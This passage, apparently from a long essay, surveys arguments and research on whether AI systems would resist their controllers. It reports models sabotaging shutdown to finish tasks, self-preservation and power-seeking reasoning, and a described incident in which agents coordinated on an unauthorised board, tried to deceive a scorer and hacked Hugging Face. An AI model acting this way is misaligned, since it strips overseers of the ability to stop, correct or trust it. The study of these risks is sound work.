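People can project contentment as easily as resentment. The faithful servant is also a human idea, and masters have often believed their servants were loyal when they weren't. In 1851 the physician Samuel Cartwright told a Louisiana medical association that enslaved people who ran away had a disease, which he named drapetomania. He assumed they would otherwise be content. The managers in Čapek's *R.U.R.* make a similar assumption when they attribute a robot's refusal to work to "Robot's Cramp".

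Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist whom Quanta also interviewed, doubts that anyone would enjoy owning a truly autonomous machine. He imagines a robot that loses its skills unless it practises them, but overheats when it does. If someone gave it a job, it might ask to do it tomorrow. He used to tell his students that such a robot would probably refuse to go to Mars because of the risk.

Di Paolo belongs to a school that thinks an agent can care about something only if its own existence is precarious and depends on what it does. Language models fail this test, since nothing they write affects whether they continue to exist. So he gives no reason to expect current systems to revolt. But he does cast doubt on the popular hope that a machine could have a will of its own and also be glad to do whatever anyone asks, at any hour. His theory is contested, and it concerns what a machine could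 care about, not what it might do.

People who expect AI to obey can base that expectation on its design, without assuming the machine is content. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry quotes the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who says a superintelligent AI would simply wait for input because its builders designed it to. This is a better argument than an appeal to the machine's good nature, but it amounts to a prediction that the design will work as intended, and Kaplan's remark offers no evidence for that.

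### A worry that needs no human motives

Some of the people who worry most about AI have themselves complained about projection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, recalled in a 2008 book chapter the covers of old science-fiction magazines, on which a monster from space carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had apparently not asked why a giant insect would find her attractive. Yudkowsky himself worries that people will specify a machine's goal badly, so that pursuing it happens to be incompatible with human survival. Also in 2008, in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AIs would have a strong drive to preserve themselves "unless they are explicitly constructed otherwise". He thought they would acquire this drive because staying in operation helps with almost any goal, not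 because they would inherit it from anyone.

Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, put this to LeCun and Zador in a public exchange in 2019, preserved in the forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee and which has good reason to disable anyone who might switch it off. He stressed that nobody had given it hatred, a love of power or a survival instinct. LeCun replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build such a machine without safeguards, and compared doing so to building a car without brakes.

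*Don't Fear the Terminator* argues instead that machines lack dangerous drives because they never evolved. The argument in the exchange with Russell is that competent people will design those drives out, which implies that somebody has to. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who moderated, concluded that the disagreement was about whether people can get a machine's values right, and that it was not clear they could.

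Zador suggested that people are projecting when they imagine a robot killing its owner, because killing is what humans resort to. He said a robot powerful enough to kill could instead put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Zador may well be right that people think of murder too quickly, but the robot in his alternative still resists being switched off, and it has no more human motives than the robot that fetches coffee.

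Pinker also discusses a literal-minded machine, and calls the idea self-refuting. Its builders would have to be brilliant enough to make an all-powerful AI yet foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. The AI would have to be clever enough to rewire human brains yet too dim to see what people meant by their instructions. The objection about testing is reasonable, though how far it reassures depends on what tests can reveal. The objection about understanding conflicts with Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and motivation. A machine could understand perfectly what its owners meant and have no desire to do it, just as a lawyer can understand the spirit of a contract and still advise a client to exploit its wording.

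Boudry thinks the worry still depends on projection, only less obviously. Omohundro's reasoning applies to a machine with a goal that persists across situations, and Boudry argues that people expect such goals because evolved creatures have them. Mitchell makes almost the opposite objection, that the single-minded agent in these scenarios doesn't behave like a human. A person sent out for coffee does not gather the world's resources and make sure that nobody can stop them. She cites the writer Ted Chiang, who thinks the agent is modeled on the large corporation. Both critics could be right that the scenario is unrealistic, but it is hard to maintain that the imagined machine copies the human mind while also objecting that humans don't act that way. Whether real systems have lasting goals depends on how people build and train them.

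The evidence on this question is changing quickly. Boudry wrote in 2026 that language models will sit "impassively until the end of time" if nobody asks them anything. One reader pointed out beneath his essay that OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment that July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader claimed only that a system can act against people if it is good enough at pursuing whatever goal it has, not that the agents felt malice. The attack shows that an agent with a task can do a great deal that nobody asked for, but not that the agents wanted to survive or to rule.

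### Rebelling against the genes

The other side of the debate also draws comparisons with evolution. Natural selection "designed" humans to reproduce by keeping traits that led to more descendants, yet people use contraception. The biologist Richard Dawkins ended the original edition of *The Selfish Gene* (1976) by saying that humans alone can rebel against the genes that built them, and later gave contraception as a small everyday example. The psychologist Keith Stanovich took up the idea in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). The robots are human beings, whom he regards as vehicles that their genes built, and he urges people to put their own goals first.

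As Boudry explains, selection gave people desires for things such as food, safety, sex, friendship and status, which tended to lead to children in the conditions their ancestors lived in. It never gave them a wish to spread their genes. The "rebellion" against genes comes about because contraception breaks the link between sex and children. A couple who use it may be acting on desire for each other and concern for the children they already have. Selection produced both motives, and together they now reduce the number of descendants.

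An agent can therefore act against what a process shaped it for, even if its only desires are ones that process gave it. This bears on the premise that an agent revolts only over goals its controller did not supply. Many people limit their families for reasons that come from elsewhere, such as a career or a religion, but the couple's reasons need not. If training works at all like natural selection, an AI's makers could reward one thing and leave the AI wanting something else that usually went with it.

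Contraception is a poor model of rebellion. Genes give no orders that a couple could disobey and have no wishes that anyone could thwart. People were using contraception thousands of years before anyone had heard of a gene, and few of them can have thought of it as defiance. Boudry and Friederich note that one could describe the genes of cocker spaniels as cunningly manipulating dog breeders into copying them, but that this adds nothing to the ordinary explanation that people like floppy ears. Talk of rebelling against genes is a metaphor of the same kind. Contraception shows that an agent's behaviour can differ from the standard that shaped it, which may or may not lead to conflict with anyone.

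Selection also has no overseer who can inspect the results and intervene. If people start having fewer children, selection can counter the change only over generations, as those who have more children become more common. An AI developer can watch a model misbehave and retrain it. LeCun stressed this difference in the 2019 debate, predicting that machines would be far easier to control than people because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly.

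Being able to correct an AI is a great advantage, but it also creates an occasion for resistance that humans never had with evolution. An AI might face a developer who intends to change what it wants, whereas natural selection does not change a living person's desire to use contraception.

Stanovich retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Daniel Dennett that comes closer to the case of AI. Someone who wants to live in a later century has himself frozen in a capsule and builds a robot to carry and protect it. He can't foresee what the robot will encounter, so he gives it general goals and leaves it to work out the details. Over the centuries, it may take up projects that do him no good, or let other robots talk it into serving their ends. The designer in this story is real and has real wishes, and he resembles the genes only because he is asleep. If he woke every morning and checked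 the robot's plans, he could correct it before it strayed far, as long as the robot let him.

### Bred for docility

Dogs make a better comparison in this respect, because breeders do inspect and correct. Boudry and Friederich use them to answer the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that competition between AI developers already amounts to natural selection and will favour selfish machines. Hendrycks relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, some variants must survive and multiply more than others, and offspring must inherit the difference.

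Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet all three conditions, yet many breeds are meek. An animal's temperament depends on who controls breeding. People have generally killed dogs that attacked humans, or kept them from breeding, so gentler dogs often had more offspring. Boudry and Friederich expect AI companies to similarly weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit.

They caution that "domesticated" means only that humans control reproduction. Some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, accept a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios that humans control and "ecosystem" scenarios that nobody controls. But they find domestication less comforting, because farmers select animals for things like milk and fur, which don't affect whether the farmer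 stays in charge. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and humans stay in charge of animals because their own cognitive ability is superior.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), responds that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming any harder to control. This example is weaker than it looks, because a chess program learns nothing about people or computers. An agent that writes software and carries out long tasks has to learn about both, and some of that knowledge would help it avoid being stopped.

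In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that developers can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but points out that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Their animals, however, couldn't find out what the breeder was looking for and pretend to have it. Boudry and Friederich consider an AI that does exactly this. They object that a machine which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so the explanation is circular. That is a fair objection to an account of how selfishness evolves, but a weaker reason to expect obedience, because a machine would have a motive to pretend if retraining threatened to remove any goal it had, even delivering parcels.

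Both sides agree that control over copying is crucial. Domestic animals that escape and breed on their own go feral, and selection then favours whatever helps them survive. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting. They accept that the systems did not evolve this ability, but think it could make uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry would ban the release of self-replicating agents, though he doubts that feral ones would end the world. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without either winning permanently.

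Even a thoroughly domesticated dog can disobey, and not always because some wildness remains in it. Shepherds bred border collies to react intensely to moving animals and to take direction from people. A collie may still chase a passing car while its owner shouts at it to come back, because its desire to chase is stronger than the command. That desire comes partly from wolves, but breeders selected for it over many generations because it was useful to them.

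## How a given goal can produce resistance

An agent that can plan may disobey its controller because it works out that obeying would leave its task unfinished, even if it has no urge like the collie's. Shutdown is the clearest example, because an agent that is off can do nothing more for its goal.

### Why most goals favour staying on

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same instrumental goals useful. Omohundro's 2008 list of these included staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's abilities and acquiring resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012, arguing that some instrumental goals raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

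An AI can resist intervention because of the goal it was given. Russell's coffee machine, for example, protects itself only so that it can keep fetching coffee. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept this kind of reasoning but caution that it doesn't imply every capable AI must resist intervention.

The delivery robot could come to value staying on in the same way it came to value a charged battery. It would then have a reason to stop anyone who tries to switch it off, and that reason would come entirely from its makers.

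### A case with four endings

In a simple example, an agent must either accept shutdown and stay off for good, or keep running and move to one of three end states, A, B or C, where it will remain. It cares only about which of these four states it ends up in. An outsider who doesn't know how much the agent values each state treats the four values as independent draws from a single continuous distribution, so the probability of a tie is zero.

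Since nothing distinguishes the four draws, each state is equally likely to have the highest value. Shutdown is best for the agent in one case in four, and it does better to keep running in the other three. With *n* other end states, the probability that shutdown is best is 1/(*n* + 1), or one in a hundred if *n* is 99.

The same result follows from counting, without using probability. Four different values, say 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and shutdown has the highest value in only six of them.

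The agent wants to reach A, B or C, and it can't do that if it is off. Being on has no value of its own here. Suppose also that the designers chose all four values on purpose, so that no desire came from outside. In 18 of the 24 arrangements, shutting the agent down later would still stop it from reaching the state they made it value most.

The example is a toy version of a result by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They work with Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves from state to state and collects a reward that depends on where it is. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward. They define the power an agent has in a state *s* as

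POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in that state, *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from there onwards, and E is the average over all the reward functions it might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

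Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. If the value of each ending in the four-ending case is drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, the agent has a power of 1/2 once it is off. While it can still choose among A, B and C, it has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such draws.

Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options give an agent at least as much power under most reward functions. One set of options counts as larger than another if it contains a copy of the other with the states relabelled. An agent that is off can only stay off, so in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues offer this as a reply to people who think the worry about AI seeking power comes from projecting human instincts onto machines, citing LeCun, Zador and Pinker as examples. The tendency depends on the environment's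 structure, so a machine without human instincts would have it too.

Real systems do not follow optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to many other ways of deciding, including any that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. Roughly, the extension requires that changing the agent's target could redirect it from one outcome to another.

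An agent that strongly values being shut down may also be a problem, because it has a reason to get someone to press the shutdown button. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. An agent that doesn't care how long it runs would do neither. Thornley (2025) bases the training method proposed in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* on this idea.

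### Whether trained goals resemble random draws

The one-in-four figure depends on assumptions that several philosophers reject. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also assigns an agent's desires at random but finds weaker tendencies. His agent is somewhat biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more options later.

These biases can conflict. An action that opens up many later choices is part of more of the agent's possible plans, but it also makes the future harder to predict. When a reader asked Gallow about such a case, he said he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

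A small change to the four-ending case has a similar effect. Suppose an agent that keeps running can't choose among A, B and C but lands in one at random, with equal probability. Staying on is then worth the average of the three values instead of the highest. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown is now the better choice half the time. The original result therefore depended on the agent's control over what happened next, and an agent that expected little control would have less reason to stay on.

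In a draft of his paper, Gallow concluded that we should not think such an agent more likely than not to act to promote its own survival. A critic replied that his models couldn't show this because they contain no action resembling those on Bostrom's list. Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an agent might have good reason to resist being shut down but no reason to resist a change to its goals.

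Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, which is missing. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic and tries to state precisely what is true in Bostrom's idea. But it concedes that in many situations no available option gives clearly more power than the others, so the tendency to pursue power doesn't help predict what the agent will do.

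*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid Gallow's objection by not assuming any spread of goals. It treats the possibility that humans will override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent, whatever its goal. It gives only the direction of the resulting incentive, not its size, and acknowledges that an incentive to resist is not a prediction that the agent will resist.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks the usual argument conflates the claim that power would help with many goals with the claim that agents with many different goals will pursue it. He is sure that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Likewise, an agent could see that it would deliver more parcels if it ignored the dispatcher's order to stop, but stop anyway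 because it cares more about other things.

He also objects to how the theorem counts states. He replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the four-ending case, dividing "off" into 97 slightly different ways of being off would make an off state the best one 97 times in a hundred.

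Thorstad sees two possible replies. If the result is genuine, designers can solve the problem by building Dreamland. If a clever agent would instead treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, we can learn little about agents' goals from the number of states. The second reply seems right, so we shouldn't read the one-in-four figure as an estimate of how real machines will behave. This doesn't affect the coffee argument, which depends on the machine's goal rather than on a count of states.

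The argument from rearranging an agent's values has a similar weakness. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of those numbers would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. The rearrangements matter only if training could easily have produced them. Thorstad says he would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and doubts that a different childhood could easily have reversed that preference. There are many more crimes he could commit against her than ways he could help her, but that does not make him more likely to commit one.

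Trained goals aren't random, but whether that is reassuring depends on what the training rewards. Developers reward models for finishing tasks, and an agent that wants to finish its task will rank being shut down halfway through near the bottom of its possible outcomes. Developers also train models to follow instructions, which should make them less likely to resist an instruction to shut down. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites an experiment with text-based games in which the language models trained to maximise the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions. It also warns that punishing the power-seeking that people notice could teach a model to seek power discreetly, since power often helps it earn reward.

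Thorstad places some hope in the moral understanding of language models. Russell imagined a machine that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer as fast as possible. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do that, and it said no and gave the right reasons. But an answer in conversation is weak evidence of what a model would do when carrying out a task.

The claim Thorstad mainly disputes is also much stronger than resistance requires. He argues that no one has shown that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. An agent could keep working after one order to stop without any interest in disempowering humanity.

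### Advantage without obstruction

So far the agent has resisted because somebody was about to stop it, but the same reasoning applies when nobody is. Turner and colleagues retell an example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, in which a machine is given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The machine might turn the planet, along with everyone on it, into computers. It would do this because more computers would help it with the proof, even though no one had ordered it to stop or tried to unplug it.

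It is clearer to say that an agent can act against people who have blocked nothing than to call a machine "frustrated" because it lacks computers. If that counted as frustration, every agent that could do better at anything would be frustrated, and the word would no longer distinguish a prisoner from someone who would like a larger house. The rebels who seek diamonds in economists' models of civil war are a borderline case because soldiers guard the mine, though an unguarded mine would attract them even more.

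Whether taking resources this way is rebellion depends on what the controllers have said. If the delivery company has forbidden its robots to use other firms' chargers and a robot uses one anyway, it is disobeying an order. That order also kept the robot from the electricity, so its controllers were blocking one of its goals. If the company never mentioned chargers, the robot has disobeyed nobody, although the company may still have lost control of its fleet.

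Pre-emptive resistance is an intermediate case. Russell's coffee-fetching machine disables people who might switch it off before they try. It can still fetch coffee at that point, but it acts because it expects to be stopped. The premise that agents revolt only when a controller frustrates a goal would therefore have to cover expected frustration too. A controller can't always avoid creating that expectation, since having an off switch may be enough.

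### The shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether current models resist when a shutdown interrupts a task. It gave a model a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message that the machine would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. The model could let that happen, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on.

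*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials of this kind on thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown to finish the task. The models differed greatly, and some interfered in up to 97 per cent of trials (95 per cent confidence interval 96 to 98) even when the instructions explicitly told them not to.

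Both the wording and the placement of the instruction mattered. Developers normally put standing instructions in the system prompt, a block of text that comes before anything the user writes. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. One might expect the opposite from a model that was weighing whose authority to respect.

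In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test to find out why this happens, working mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team ran 1,000 episodes under each condition and recorded how often the model immediately complied with the shutdown.

| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
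| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with notice that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

DeepMind counted a model as complying only if its very next action was to request the next problem. If it first looked around, tried to hand in its answers early or saved its work, the episode counted as a failure even if it then let the shutdown happen. Gemini's 7 per cent compliance rate therefore doesn't mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of episodes. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

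The model's written reasoning helps to explain the failures. Whenever Gemini did not comply despite an advance warning, it wrote that it had to find a way to complete its main task or at least avoid losing its progress. It also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of the failures without a warning and 89 per cent of the much smaller number with one. Another copy of Gemini did most of this classifying, and people checked a sample. One of the DeepMind researchers compared Gemini's position to that of someone in an escape room who hears a voice announce that taking the key will end the game early. Most players would assume that the announcement was part of the puzzle. A commenter thought the original instructions were clearer than that, and compared them to telling someone about to take a quiz to let go of the pen if anybody comes for it, in which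 case it would still be odd to hide the pen.

The wording that brought compliance to 100 per cent gave shutdown priority and included an instruction to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. The same wording worked on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, in 500 episodes each, even with an added statement that the model would be wiped and replaced. No failures in 1,000 episodes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, and the DeepMind team accepts that a larger sample or a modified test might bring some resistance back.

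The last row of the table is the most useful for the question of frustration. The models there received the original, unclear instructions, but they had already submitted their answers before the shutdown, so it had nothing left to block. All three models complied every time. A model that valued survival for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist then as before.

### How general the tendency is

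Palisade also tried clearer instructions, but they reduced resistance without eliminating it. DeepMind ran Palisade's clarified prompts in its own version of the test and found that they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts. A member of the Palisade team has replied that telling models that shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions did not eliminate resistance in every model Palisade tried.

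The two groups disagree less than this suggests. The Palisade researcher said both groups attribute the behaviour largely to something like a drive to complete tasks, and that Palisade had never claimed to have found a will to survive. He also thinks the success of one prompt proves little, because people who search enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour. DeepMind's team says its results do not rule out a mild preference for survival, which this test is too noisy to measure.

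They differ more over how worrying the result is. The DeepMind team mainly sees a risk of accidents, where unclear instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intends. One of its members distinguishes a narrow tendency from a general one. A model with the narrow tendency protects a task someone has just given it, while a model with the general one resists shutdown to protect a goal that it acquired in training and keeps across conversations. He finds the narrow tendency much less frightening, because people who can set a model's goals in plain language can also add limits that take priority.

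A critic answered that a model can be dangerous without a lasting goal of staying on. If it works out anew in every conversation that staying on would help with its task, it will behave much as it would if it had that goal. He also doubted that limits in plain language would be enough. An instruction about shutdown may stop a model from resisting shutdown, but many other unwanted actions would also help with its task, and somebody would have to think of each in advance. The DeepMind researcher thought a general rule to do nothing the creators would object to might cover them. The experiments can't settle this, since they only tested whether a rule about shutdown stops a model from resisting shutdown.

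On either view, the models resisted for the sake of an earlier goal, because they had a task before the shutdown threatened it. But the people who set that task also arranged the shutdown, so a model that sabotaged the shutdown to finish its maths was defying its controllers to do something they had asked for.

Someone who thinks rebellion requires an independent goal could reply that the models misunderstood. This is plausible for many of Gemini's failures but harder to believe of models that interfered after being explicitly told not to. Another reply is that the user supplied only the maths problems, while the determination to finish them came from the company that trained the model. Part of the motive would then be independent of the user, but not of the company, which presumably also wants its models to stop when people tell them to. The results are therefore good evidence that a given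 goal can lead a model to resist its controller, but it is much less certain that the models were defying an authority they recognised.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Unlike the staged shutdown with its simple maths problems, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was real. Two organisations that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, were able to examine what the agents wrote during it. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They had to leave much of the reading to other AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable.

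OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible to complete through the given flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and soon found one that would give them the right string for any task. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and reject any string obtained in the wrong way.

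According to the investigators, the agents were wrong about this, because OpenAI was not using any such check and they could have got full marks by handing in the strings they already had. Instead, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart used an unauthorised message board to work on deceiving the scorer, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main motive was to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. In a short summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) lists some less common reasons, including finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining credentials or computing facilities for the group.

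The agents with impossible tasks had an earlier goal, to get a passing score, and it was frustrated. But no one had told them to shut down or give up the goal. The obstacles were a broken task and a check that they had wrongly inferred from a paper. Hugging Face had done nothing to them. OpenAI had also given them the goal by setting the test and training the models to do well on such tests, although it wanted them to pass by showing skill.

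Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical and took part anyway. This counts against Thorstad's hope that moral understanding will keep language models from pursuing a badly specified goal. It also makes the attack look more like defiance than Gemini's confusion over a maths quiz does. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and the investigators found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. There is little sign that they were contesting OpenAI's right to make the rules they broke.

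Some of what the agents did had little to do with any obstacle. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that agents were often keen to help their "peers" or increase the group's general capabilities, even when this didn't particularly help with their own tasks. They also worked to get freer access to the internet. This is closer to Minsky's machine than to an agent resisting shutdown, because they were collecting things that might prove useful. Opportunity also mattered, as it does in human revolts, since many of the agents ran for days at a time on systems through which they could contact one another.

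Some agents even took risks with their own runs. To find out how the scorer behaved, the group needed members to try things that would probably make them fail their tasks, and agents pressed each other to volunteer. Several that agreed ended their runs early. Instrumental convergence can explain this behavior in a way that an instinct for self-preservation would not, since it implies that an agent values continuing to run only as long as this helps it achieve its goal.

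The volunteers, however, can't have been pursuing only a passing score on their own task, because they gave up their chance of one to help others. Some had little to lose, since they had already seen the forbidden string and thought the scorer would disqualify them, but that doesn't explain why they chose to help. Nobody had assigned the agents to look after each other. The investigators describe a general inclination to help peers, but they did not examine how training had produced the agents' behaviour, which was outside the terms they had agreed with OpenAI.

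## When training installs the wrong goal or overrides an earlier one

OpenAI wanted its agents to show hacking skill, but the agents pursued a passing score. Gaps like this are hard to avoid, because developers can directly reward only what a machine does, not what it wants. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward for every parcel it hands over on time, and every customer signs its screen. The robot might come to want parcels delivered, or just signatures. Either want would produce the same behaviour in training, so the developers couldn't tell from that behaviour which one they had installed.

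Training can install desires that designers did not intend, and developers usually train a model in more than one round. The argument for docile machines assumes that neither happens.

### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the first problem with a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

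The researchers then tested the trained agent in levels where the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach. It still dodged and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to move right. In training, moving right had earned exactly the same reward as going for the coin, and it seems to have been easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, with the coin as the intended objective and the end of the level as the behavioural objective. The agent kept its skill in an unfamiliar level but used it for something other than what its training had rewarded. Falling into the first pit would have shown a loss of skill instead.

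A program that did nothing but hold down the "right" key would miss the coin too, and it would be odd to say that such a program had a goal. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One explanation treats it as an agent that is optimising some reward function, and the other treats it as a mere device that isn't optimising anything. If the first gives the path a probability *p*_agt(τ) and the second *p*_dev(τ), the program has misgeneralised when it earns little reward and, on average, *p*_agt(τ) > *p*_dev(τ). Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible goal *R*:

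*P*(*R* | τ) ∝ *p*(τ | *R*) × *P*(*R*)

Under this definition, a goal is whatever best explains a pattern of competent behaviour. A system can have such a goal, and be frustrated in the sense of having it blocked, without feeling anything.

The agent misses the coin less often than the story suggests. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right still got the coin 59.13 per cent of the time in the test levels. But a baseline agent got it 55.50 per cent of the time, since the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

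### Why one reward can teach several goals

Two other experiments by Langosco and colleagues show that a reward can leave an agent's goal ambiguous. In one, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of the 102 runs they counted. Because the rewarded object in training was both yellow and a line, the agent had no reason to favour colour over shape, or the reverse.

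In the other experiment, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and fetching them wasted time. Keys had been a means of opening chests, but the agent now pursued them whether or not they helped.

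Training could also change the agents that avoid shutdown only because being off would stop them from finishing a task. If staying on has gone together with reward throughout training, an agent might come to value staying on for its own sake, as this one valued keys, and then resist shutdown even after finishing its work. The experiment doesn't show that this happens, and the language models in Google DeepMind's test gave no sign of it, since they accepted shutdown every time once they had submitted their answers.

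In CoinRun, goal misgeneralisation fell sharply when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of each level could find coins anywhere in a level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training an agent to minimise its worst expected regret, instead of maximising its average reward as ordinary training does. Regret is the gap between what the agent earned in a level and the most it could have earned there. Rare levels have little effect on average reward, but an agent that minimises its worst expected regret can't neglect them, especially those in which a wrong goal does badly. The paper proves that misgeneralisation can occur under the ordinary objective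 but not under the proposed one. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the policy that minimises worst expected regret.

All these remedies need situations in which the intended goal and its alternatives lead to different behavior. The researchers knew the coin was next to the wall because they had put it there, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant has no list of everything that accompanied reward in training.

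### Unintended preferences in language models

In larger systems it is harder to say which mistake the developers made. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong thing. In one experiment it describes, people's feedback on an AI system's answers made the system better at convincing them that it was right but no better at being right. The people presumably wanted correct answers but rewarded answers that looked correct to them.

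Fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a small set of examples) in one narrow area can also make it misaligned in general, even if nobody intended that. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) places this more recent finding, called emergent misalignment, alongside goal misgeneralisation. Researchers have produced the effect with examples of harmful advice, cheating to earn reward, and even unpopular taste in art.

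Many unintended preferences are probably much duller. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave twenty models from ten companies, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, pairs of tasks to choose from. The models had to start the task they chose, so they weren't merely stating an opinion. In one experiment, both tasks were the same job, but one was exactly twice as long. Some jobs were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting numbers into Roman numerals. Others were creative, such as writing crossword clues or inventing silly meanings for acronyms.

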